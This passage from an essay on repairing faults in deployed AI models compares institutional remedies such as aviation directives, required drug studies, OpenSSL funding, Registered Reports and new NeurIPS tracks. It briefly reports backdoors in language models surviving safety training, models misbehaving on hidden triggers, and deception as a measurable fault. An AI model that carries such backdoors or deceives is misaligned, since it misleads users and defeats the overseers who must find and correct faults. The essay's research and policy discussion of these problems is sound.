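If METR is right, some unrepaired faults are tolerable for now because the models can't do enough damage with them, but that protection weakens as models become more capable. In a separate review published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A fault such as motivated reasoning does more harm in a more capable model, even if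 it is no more common. Repairs that aren't worth making today may be worth making a model or two later, and developers can't count on having the methods ready unless they have practised on current models.

Like the capability trap, this is a better argument for methods that carry over to later models than for patching every current one.

### How much status explains

Low status probably explains less of the pattern in alignment than elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers have published papers showing that popular remedies fail, and Dubiński co-wrote both the paper on conditional misalignment and the one on clean data. The priority rule may still discourage follow-up. None of the experiments above tested whether a repair still held a year later, but there are far too few of them to show how rare such tests are.

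Technical difficulty explains more of the failure to repair models than underinvestment does, at least for hidden faults. Backdoors survived standard safety training in 2024, and models treated with remedies in 2026 still misbehaved in response to triggers that nobody could list in advance. The researchers in both cases were trying to remove the behaviour and had good reason to report success.

Difficulty is a poor explanation for why easily measured faults go unrepaired. If agents could close most of the gap on deception with half-hour training runs, the problem was tractable. Chen and colleagues say that researchers' time limits progress on such faults, because each fix needs a slow cycle of proposing, training and checking. Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. This shortage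 of people could leave repair undone even if everyone respected the work. It could also let status influence which projects get done, since people with more ideas than time will tend to pick the exciting ones.

Restricted access limits what outside researchers can contribute. Academics mostly run these experiments on small open-weight models, and even invited reviewers face limits on what they can share. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. That assessment concerned the speed of research, not repair, but a company could give the same reason for withholding the training data behind a successful fix.

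Inside the companies, commercial timing probably matters more than status or access. Staff have the weights and the incident records, but they also have to finish the next model and sell a product. A safety team with higher status might have persuaded Anthropic to keep the boundary training in Mythos 5, but it would still have been arguing for a less usable model.

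## Institutional changes that increased repair in other fields

If commercial timing holds back repair inside AI companies more than low status does, praising the people who repair models won't achieve much by itself. Other fields have tried stronger remedies. Aviation and medicine rely mainly on legal duties, the software project OpenSSL received funding, psychology journals changed how researchers earn credit, and software engineers built shared tests of bug fixing. Nobody assigned these changes at random, so the evidence comes from comparisons over time or between groups that also differed in other ways.

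### Orders to repair aircraft

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, replace or change something. An airline cannot refuse to comply because the fix is too expensive. Under *14 C.F.R. Part 39*, the order still applies if an owner has modified the aircraft, though the owner can propose another way to make it safe.

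In AOPA's *Keeping 'em flying*, a pilot describes surviving a seat failure in a small Cessna. The same failure killed another pilot and two passengers during a takeoff in June 1980. After this and other accidents, the FAA issued a directive in 1987 that eventually required the owners of all 36,000 affected airplanes to inspect and repair the seat mountings.

Owners do not always comply with directives. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1990) reported that accident investigations and special inspections had revealed significant noncompliance. Routine inspections did not always check compliance, because the FAA's guidelines left too much to inspectors' discretion. In 2008, FAA inspectors found 98% compliance in more than 5,600 audits of directives at US airlines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Announces Results of Compliance Audits, Updates Safety Commitments*. The airlines corrected the remaining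 cases before the aircraft flew again.

These findings don't prove that compliance improved. Accident investigators examine aircraft that have already had trouble, so they are likely to find more violations than a broad audit would. The FAA was also auditing a system it ran. Still, airlines in that audit complied far more often than drug companies have met deadlines for required studies in children (described below).

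Strict orders can also be badly written or enforced. A 2006 directive required airlines to inspect and secure wiring in the wheel wells of MD-80 jets, and in 2008 American Airlines cancelled thousands of flights while it made its aircraft comply with the details. FAA's *AD Process Report* (2009), a review of that directive, found instances of poor judgement and found that the agency's specialists in aircraft operation and maintenance had not fully taken part in the process.

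The effect of directives on accidents is uncertain. *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (National Research Council, 1998) reports that the accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years. Aircraft malfunctions contributed to a relatively small fraction of accidents, while more than half of fatal accidents involved a pilot losing control or flying into the ground. Malfunctions may cause few accidents because directives work, or malfunctions may never have been the main danger.

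The FAA also has to hear about faults before it can order repairs. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names before sharing a report and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, and it is hard to say how many repairs the system has caused.

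### Studies that drug companies owe

Many medicines go on sale before anyone has tested a dose for children, so doctors have to rely on adult data and experience. Since 2003, the Pediatric Research Equity Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require companies to study certain new drugs in children, often after the drug is on sale. A 2007 law also let the agency require studies of serious safety risks. These studies can lead to a repair when the company corrects the drug's label.

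The 2007 law also required the FDA to review its backlog of open studies every year and report to Congress. The backlog held 1,636 studies when the law passed, and the FDA had closed 98% of them by the end of 2024, according to the agency's report *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. That figure overstates how many studies the companies completed. In about a quarter of the 1,636 cases, the FDA released the company from its obligation because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the drug had been withdrawn.

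Much of the early progress also came from the FDA clearing its own backlog. At the first annual review, companies had submitted final reports for 565 studies in the agency's main drug division that were still waiting for a decision. Three reviews later, only 113 were waiting, and the number the FDA had accepted as complete had risen from 209 to 827. A duty to publish these counts may therefore have improved the regulator's performance as much as the companies'.

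Companies have been slow with newer studies too. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that, by September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, and another 24% were behind schedule. Companies had fulfilled 69% of the 100 studies that they agreed to do that year without a legal requirement. The two groups contain different kinds of study, so the lower rate for required studies does not mean that legal requirements are counterproductive. The required studies include trials in children, which often have to wait for more safety data from adults.

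A better comparison is between studies required for different reasons, because the penalties varied with the reason. The table uses the FDA's figures for required studies that were still open.

| Reason for the study | Open studies | Behind schedule or ended early |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use in children | 620 | 41% |
| Serious safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| Confirming the benefit of a drug approved early | 113 | 17% |

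McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) point out in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* that the law let the FDA fine companies that neglected required studies in adults, but not in children. The table fits the idea that fines matter, though studies in children may also be harder to carry out, which would produce the same pattern. On the other hand, when the FDA extends a deadline for a study in children, it treats the new date as the original deadline, so the 41% leaves out some late studies.

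For studies in children, the FDA relied on public letters, which did little. McGonigle and Bourgeois examined 137 such studies of drugs approved between 2015 and 2019, of which 65 fell behind schedule. The FDA sent letters for nine delayed studies. Companies later completed two of them, but the other seven were still delayed a median of about four years after the letter.

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 studies in children that were due by the end of 2024. Companies finished 24% by the original deadline and 55% overall. Of the 117 drugs involved, 55% had labels that included results from the studies. Adding an approval for children to the label took an average of 5.7 years, while adding a finding that the drug lacked safety or benefit for them took 8.3 years. No comparable group of drugs was exempt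 from the law, so we can't tell how many of these studies companies would have done without it.

Congress strengthened the law on February 3, 2026. Karst (2026) explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that companies can now face financial and criminal penalties if they did not exercise due diligence. The FDA must first send the company a letter and give it 45 days to reply. It is too early to know whether the change has reduced delays.

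Karst, a lawyer, objects that the studies are expensive and can make a profitable drug worthless. The new penalties do not apply once a company stops selling a drug. A company might also avoid the requirement by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product, which the requirement does not cover, and then giving up the original approval, though Karst knows of no company that has done this.

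A duty to repair would be easier to escape with AI models than with products in other fields. A developer that plans to retire a model within months could let the duty lapse, then release a successor with the same fault under a new name. A law on model repair would have to attach the duty to the fault or the developer, not only to one version.

Starting the follow-up work before a product goes on sale may also help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on condition that the company later confirmed their benefit. Companies finished the confirmatory trials faster when they had started them before the early approval. Those trials may also have been easier to run, but starting early plausibly helped, because a company that still needs approval has a stronger reason to cooperate.

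### Updates approved in advance

Regulation can also discourage repair. A medical device maker that needs new permission for every change may prefer to leave a mediocre model unchanged. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can seek approval for future changes in its original application. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

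The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, used such a plan to update their model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the makers had to show that the update was not materially worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. A developer could test a repaired chatbot similarly, by checking that it still gave correct doses for adults.

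Few AI medical devices have predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). A different count, in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more in radiology in 2025.

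These counts cannot all be right under one definition, since the last two add up to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference, because the agency's public database disagreed with the summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans. But even by the highest count, five in six devices have no plan.

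It is not clear why few AI-enabled devices have predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues thought makers with differing levels of experience could use the process, and concluded that unidentified barriers remained. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so uptake may still rise. A plan also covers only changes that the maker foresaw, so it is less useful for unexpected faults. The counts record permission to make updates, so they do not show how many devices have been repaired.

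Permission also does little for a maker that does not know its model has become worse. None of the public summaries of the radiology devices described continuous monitoring or specified a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event.

More abrupt failures do get noticed. MedTech Dive reported on a study of 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The FDA also counts corrections made while a device stays in service as recalls, so some of these may have been repairs in the strict sense.

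### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a more general duty to correct AI products. It applies mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices. Providers must collect data on how a system performs throughout its life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A provider that has reason to think a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, so it may choose withdrawal over repair.

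The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system must have it assessed again, unless it defined the change in advance during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A cautious provider might put off a useful repair until regulators clarify this.

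Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems in themselves, but the Act has separate rules for the models behind them. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A single wrong dose from a chatbot might not qualify as a serious incident unless it seriously harmed a child, so developers would not have to report many ordinary faults.

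The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by its failure to supply a software update that was necessary for safety, if supplying one was within its control. This would make developers bear more of the cost of the harm, without a regulator having to find the fault first. But the injured person still has to go to court, and most wrong answers from a model do too little damage to be worth a lawsuit.

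### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts connections between computers. On April 7, 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

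The project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had at most one full-time developer. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* quotes the project's fundraiser, who thought it needed at least six. According to an article in ACM Queue, $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. The project had a backlog of nearly 1,500 reported problems.

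People proposed both replacing OpenSSL and repairing it. Google and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system each copied its code to start a separate library. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support OpenSSL and other neglected projects. According to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*, 19 companies committed almost $4 million to it. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers.

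Walden compared the project before and after Heartbleed. Commits rose from about 60 a month over the first 16 years to 195 a month in the nearly six years afterward. The developers deleted old code, adopted a common style, began requiring reviews and wrote many more automatic tests. The number of people who had contributed code grew from 51 to 554, although 331 of the later contributors made only one commit.

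| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Of the 91 OpenSSL vulnerabilities reported between 2014 and 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were already there, and people found them once they started looking, so this table does not show that OpenSSL became much less safe in 2014. A count of known faults in an AI model has the same weakness as a measure of safety, since a developer that looks harder will have more faults to report.

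In Walden's measures, the deepest nesting of instructions in the code fell from 13 levels to seven in the month when the team reformatted every file, so that drop may partly reflect layout. The larger changes lasted, and five years later the code was still becoming less complex and the team was still using the new testing practices.

Along with money, Heartbleed brought the project publicity, new volunteers and a move to GitHub, a website where outsiders can easily propose changes. Walden had no similar project that received attention without money, so we can't separate the effects of money and attention. Still, four full-time developers very likely made a difference to a team that had previously had at most one.

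The funding also arrived only after a disaster. According to the *ACM Queue* article, many other projects remained in the state OpenSSL had been in. A repair protects only the people who install it. Walden cites research that found the 100 most popular websites patched Heartbleed within 48 hours, while less popular sites took longer.

Paying developers does not guarantee that they will work on security. The Linux Foundation (2020) and Harvard researchers surveyed contributors to free and open-source software. Respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their time on security and had little desire to spend more, according to BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time*. Yet more than half were paid for their open-source work. They contributed mainly to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn, or to do something creative.

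The 2.27% measures time spent on security, so it would leave out repairs such as fixing ordinary bugs. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reports that just over 600 of the 1,866 responses were complete. But the result fits the history of OpenSSL, where the initiative funded specific people to do specific work. A general grant to a popular project might have paid for new features instead.

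### Publishing a study whatever it finds

Psychologists had a related problem with checking published results. Journals preferred positive findings, so a researcher who tested a hypothesis and found no support for it might have nothing to publish. In 2013, the journal *Cortex* introduced Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

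*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was checked for support, which was found in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of that gap may reflect the choice of studies. Researchers may use the new format for hypotheses they already doubt, and more than half of the Registered Reports were attempts to replicate earlier work. But even among those that tested new hypotheses, only about half had positive results. It seems unlikely that psychologists' ordinary hypotheses are right 96% of the time, so the format has probably brought many negative results into print.

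Registered Reports do not seem to have lowered the quality of research. In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to judge Registered Reports and standard papers. They rated Registered Reports higher for the rigour of their methods and about the same for novelty.

Registered Reports reduce the risk of doing a check, although they repair nothing directly, and publishing a failed replication does not correct the original paper. Under the usual system, a researcher testing whether a correction to the doses a chatbot recommends still works after a year might spend months finding only that it does, which reviewers could dismiss as uninteresting. With a Registered Report, the researcher would know before starting that the result would be published. Machine learning conferences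 have their own ways of accepting unusual work, but they need to remove much the same obstacle.

The format suits questions that can wait better than urgent faults. Reviewing a plan can take months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. The format would work best with open-weight models, which researchers can keep copies of, or with questions about a whole class of repairs.

### Collections of real bugs

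Software engineers made the repair of ordinary code easier to measure by creating a shared collection of bugs. Before that, researchers could test a new repair method on whatever examples they liked, which made methods hard to compare. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released *Defects4J*, a collection of 357 real bugs from five Java programs. Each bug came with the faulty code, the developers' correction and at least one test that failed before the correction and passed after it.

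*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea for language models. It contains 2,294 problems that users or developers had reported in 12 Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and must write a change that makes the relevant tests pass without breaking others. The best model originally solved about 2%. In 2024, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to release SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had checked. AI companies began to feature scores on it in their announcements. By early 2026, the best models were solving about 80%.

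Companies that had seldom publicised maintenance began competing to lead the benchmark's ranking for bug fixing. This gave developers a reason to train models to correct existing code as well as write new code. The benchmark probably did not cause most of the models' improvement, since they also became better at mathematics and many other tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models and recommended a newer, harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 59% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory because the bugs and fixes were public. *Defects4J* has the same weakness, because its fixes have been public for more than a decade.

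High scores also do not measure how much software has been repaired, because developers had already fixed every bug in these collections. Users benefit only later, when programmers apply the same model to unfixed bugs. A benchmark for repairing AI models could similarly make repair research respectable years before that research led to a fix in any deployed chatbot.

### Which levers did what

The cases separate fairly well into changes that produced more repair and changes that gave it more standing.

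| Change | Main lever | Amount of repair or follow-up | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directives | Legal duty | High compliance by 2008 | No good evidence |
| Required drug studies | Legal duty | Many completed, often years late | No good evidence |
| Updates approved in advance | Easier permission | Unknown, since few makers have plans | No good evidence |
| OpenSSL funding | Money | About three times as many code changes | More outside contributors |
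| Registered Reports | Credit | More negative results in print | Higher for careful checks |
| Bug collections | Measurable target | Indirect, through better tools | Much higher |

Legal duties to repair have had very different results. An airline that ignores a directive is barred from flying the aircraft, so it loses revenue immediately. A drug company that delayed a study in children usually got an extension or, at worst, a public letter, and went on selling the drug. The strength of the penalty probably explains part of the difference, but so does the difficulty of the work. A mechanic can replace a seat rail in an afternoon, whereas a trial in children takes years and may never enroll enough patients. A duty to repair AI models would likewise be easier to meet for a fault that a filter can block than for one whose cause nobody understands.

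Funding worked at OpenSSL because people on the project knew what needed doing but had too little time to do it. Funding would do less for a fault that researchers don't know how to remove. Credit and benchmarks may be more useful there, because they attract people to unsolved problems. They are also cheaper, but they can reward work that looks like repair and helps nobody, as the usual tests of model editing did.

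All of these changes depend on practical arrangements. The FAA knows each aircraft's owner and design. OpenSSL had a team that could publish an official correction. Bug collections need an unchanging copy of the faulty program. Deployed models have some of these arrangements, and which ones they have depends mainly on who holds the weights.

| What repair needs | Model that a company hosts | Open-weight model |
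|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Yes, the developer | Only for the official version |
| Copies that someone can trace | Mostly, though customers may have their own variants | No |
| A channel for reporting faults | Yes, but the developer runs it | Public forums, where nobody has to respond |
| A fixed copy to test repairs on | Inside the company | Yes, for anyone |
| An outside check on the repair | Rare | Possible for anyone with enough computing power |

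Something like an airworthiness directive would suit a hosted model, because one company controls nearly all the copies and can change them within days, which is far easier than finding 36,000 airplanes. However, no authority exists that can establish the fault and confirm the repair. An engineer who knows that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses can tell a manager but has no outside body like NASA to tell in confidence and without risk.

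Open-weight models are closer to OpenSSL. A directive to every user would be impossible to enforce, because nobody knows who they are. A funded team could still publish corrected versions, keep a public list of known faults and warn the websites that distribute the old weights. As with Heartbleed, the largest users would probably install a correction quickly and many others would be slow. The team would therefore also need to make the new version easy to adopt.

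## Reforms within machine learning

Conferences decide which papers to publish, so they control much of the credit that machine learning researchers compete for. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, has made several changes to reward work that its reviewers had tended to pass over.

### The Datasets and Benchmarks track

In 2021 NeurIPS set up a separate track for datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods, because papers on these subjects often did not fit a conference built around new algorithms. Submissions grew from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The track was not an easy way into the conference, since it accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, close to the main track's rate. Some of the growth reflected the expansion of the whole field,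 but the track probably also drew researchers into work for which they had previously received little credit.

NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted to its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2025 introduced new datasets. A researcher would probably find it easier to publish a new collection of questions about children's medicines than to publish corrections to the wrong answers in someone else's collection. The 84% is only a rough guide to how little upkeep the track attracted, since a "new" dataset may be a cleaned-up version of an old one.

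In a survey of 851 authors after the 2025 decisions, a quarter said the quality of reviews needed to improve. Their complaints included reviewers who cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, though NeurIPS does not say how many people raised this.

One rule introduced in 2025 helps with upkeep by requiring authors to keep their datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in a standard format that software can read. The rule keeps datasets available but doesn't require anyone to correct mistakes in them. In a survey of 155 reviewers, 11% had judged the papers without looking at the datasets directly.

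NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" for 2026 and widened its scope. The conference now treats evaluation as a research subject in its own right, including audits, user studies and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as benchmarks. Authors may submit negative results, reproduce an earlier evaluation or explain why a benchmark fails, and they don't have to outperform existing methods. The new scope invites papers like *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which found that the usual tests greatly overstated how well edits work.

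However, the organisers say the track had always welcomed audits of existing datasets, so permission to submit them did not stop new datasets from dominating in 2025. The new rules will matter more if they change what reviewers reward, and a fall in the 84% would be an early sign of that.

### From a student exercise to an official track

Researchers who check other people's results have taken longer to get a place at NeurIPS. The computer scientist Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what they found. Many were students, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge.

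NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that the field usually judges work by its novelty and so does not easily reward reproducibility studies, which offer no new design, record score or dataset. The challenge's organisers therefore added incentives gradually. At first they published the studies in ReScience, a journal devoted to reproducing computational research. In 2023 they moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal within the field. They held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, and in 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

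The new status has limits. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper before the track will consider it, and the paper stays in TMLR's proceedings rather than NeurIPS's. Authors can present only in Sydney, not at the conference's other sites in Atlanta and Paris. Still, NeurIPS counts reproducibility among its core tracks and guarantees each accepted paper a conference place for one author.

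MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 for its journal track, which is for work already published in one of three journals. MLRC's number is low partly because of its conditions of entry, so it is not a count of all the reproducibility research done that year. Four of the 16 papers cover just two original studies, each retested by two teams.

Judging by their titles, none of the 16 papers corrects a model that people are using, but three retest methods for correcting models. Two examine FACTER, a method meant to make a model's outputs fairer partly by repairing its prompts, and one examines a way to find and reduce biases in image recognition. The track can therefore reward checks on repair methods. The best paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind papers from NeurIPS 2025. If such audits prove reliable, researchers could do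 much more checking for the same effort.

### Refutations and critiques

A result can be reproducible and still support the wrong conclusion. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed that machine learning conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would also cover bad assumptions, unfair comparisons and misleading interpretations. One of its examples is research predicting that models trained on other models' output would quickly degrade. Critics showed that models degraded quickly when each one learned only from the previous one's output, but hardly at all when the training data also included human writing.

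Journals can attach a correction to a paper or force its retraction. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine learning conferences generally can't do either, and that critics end up posting on blogs and social media. In one case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked better than a standard one only because the new algorithm's developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher didn't write a paper about this because they believed the field wouldn't value it.

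Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper, and how influential that paper was. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues base the proposal on the Datasets and Benchmarks track, since its founders had also argued that the main track gave people too little reason to do necessary work.

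One objection that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss is that the main tracks already accept important critiques, including one that won an award for showing that much of the apparent progress in a branch of reinforcement learning was illusory. They reply that critiques are harder to get through review, because most reviewers don't care about the criticized paper and a few have ties to it. This is plausible, but they rely mostly on anecdotes and admit that better evidence is scarce. Comparing acceptance rates for critiques and for new methods of similar quality would show whether they are right.

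A second worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. AI has made this more serious by making plausible-looking critiques easy to write. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 of about 970 submissions to its position paper track without review because it judged that they broke its limits on AI writing. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of one defence against deceptive inputs said it did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A right of reply would help with both problems but would slow publication.

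Three of the proposal's authors wrote *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) to show what a submission might look like. It criticised a paper on min-p, a rule for choosing each word from the probabilities that a language model assigns, arguing that the paper's evidence did not support its main claim. The min-p paper had been the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025. Schaeffer (2026) later wrote that it had left out a third of the data from its human evaluation and analysed the rest incorrectly.

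Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal at NeurIPS 2025 as one of 40 position papers that NeurIPS (2025) selected from 496, and it featured in a panel discussion there on December 4, according to NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels*. None of the core tracks for 2026 has the proposed name, but the wider evaluation track and the new reproducibility track cover much of the same ground. The min-p critique won an outstanding paper award in the reproducibility track. The proposal may have helped to bring these changes about, though in their announcement the organisers describe the reproducibility track as the next step in the challenge's history and don't mention the proposal.

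ICLR has changed less. Schaeffer wrote in April 2026 that the min-p paper had retracted figures that were a main reason for its acceptance, yet the paper kept its review scores and its place among the conference's talks. ICLR had no procedure for reconsidering it.

### Corrected papers and uncorrected models

All these reforms reward people for correcting papers, datasets and tests. The award-winning critique of min-p corrected the record about the method, but any company that had built min-p into a product would still have to decide whether to remove it.

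Suppose a team repairs the chatbot that gave a child the adult dose. If the team invented a new method, it could submit a paper to the main track. It could also submit its dosage questions to the evaluation track, or retest a published editing method for the reproducibility track if the method appeared in 2025 or later. What matters to parents is that the chatbot gives the right dose after the repair and still does a year later, but the team would have more trouble publishing that result because it is neither a new method nor a test of a published claim.

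Conference schedules are another obstacle. Full papers for the NeurIPS 2026 evaluation track were due on May 6, NeurIPS planned to announce decisions on September 24, and the conference is in December. The seven months from submission to conference are a large part of the time a hosted model stays in service. A journal that takes submissions all year, such as TMLR, would suit reports of repairs better.

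### Models built like open-source software

In a 2021 essay, *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel observed that developers rarely update a pre-trained model after release, and usually train its successor from scratch. Open-source programs improve through smaller changes. A volunteer submits a patch that changes a few lines, automatic tests check that everything else still works, and a maintainer merges the patch and issues a new version, whose number indicates whether it is likely to break anything. Raffel proposed an equivalent of each step for models.

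Ran and colleagues proposed a similar system, modelled on Git, the software most programmers use to track and combine changes. Contributors would train a shared model on their own data and send back only the weights that mattered most. They could choose these using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight. The system could also pass a correction on to variants that customers had trained themselves.

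Merging is the hard part. In a method by Michael Matena and Raffel, software averages two versions of each weight according to their Fisher information:

w = (F₁w₁ + F₂w₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0. One team, correcting children's doses, raises it to 1.4 and finds that it matters a great deal (F₁ = 9). Another team, improving the chatbot's Portuguese, leaves it at 1.0 and finds it matters little (F₂ = 1). The merged weight is 1.36, which keeps most of the dose correction. But if the second team had lowered the weight to 0.6 and it mattered equally to both teams, the merged value would be 1.0, and both changes would be lost. Git warns programmers when two people have changed the same line, but the averaging formula always produces a number, even if the two changes are incompatible, so the developer needs tests to find out what was lost.

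In 2023, Raffel and colleagues released Git-Theta, an extension to Git that stores only the groups of weights that have changed and can merge two versions of a model. But few developers seem to have adopted even basic version control, judging by how rarely models on Hugging Face had tagged releases in 2023. Most of those models probably had too few users to need version numbers, though.

The comparison with open-source software also leaves out who would do the work. OpenSSL had the tools for patches, tests and versions long before Heartbleed, but too few people to use them. A shared model would need maintainers too, and its contributors would get less credit than they could earn by publishing a new model. Patches may also be useful only briefly if most users move to a new base model within a year. The approach seems most promising for open-weight models that people have built into products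 they can't easily change.

### Reporting a flaw

Developers can only repair faults they know about, and outsiders find many of them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that reporting flaws in general-purpose AI is far less organised than reporting security holes in ordinary software. They propose a standard report form, so that a developer can reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. They also want companies to accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security flaws, and to promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. They also propose a way to pass reports on to everyone who might have the same problem.

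The last proposal would help most with the wrong dose. A pharmacist who reports it to one company has no easy way to warn other companies, whose models may have the same fault. With a shared report, several companies could test for it. A public report could also teach people how to exploit a dangerous flaw, so whoever ran the system would sometimes have to delay publication, as security researchers do. That risk is lower for a wrong dose than for a way around a model's safeguards.

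Organisers tried out part of this idea at a hacking convention in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open-weight language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor and colleagues, *To Err Is AI*, 2024). A panel that included staff from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation. The exercise showed that a developer can handle reports from hundreds of strangers. But a successful report led to a change in the documentation, and the flaw itself could remain in the model.

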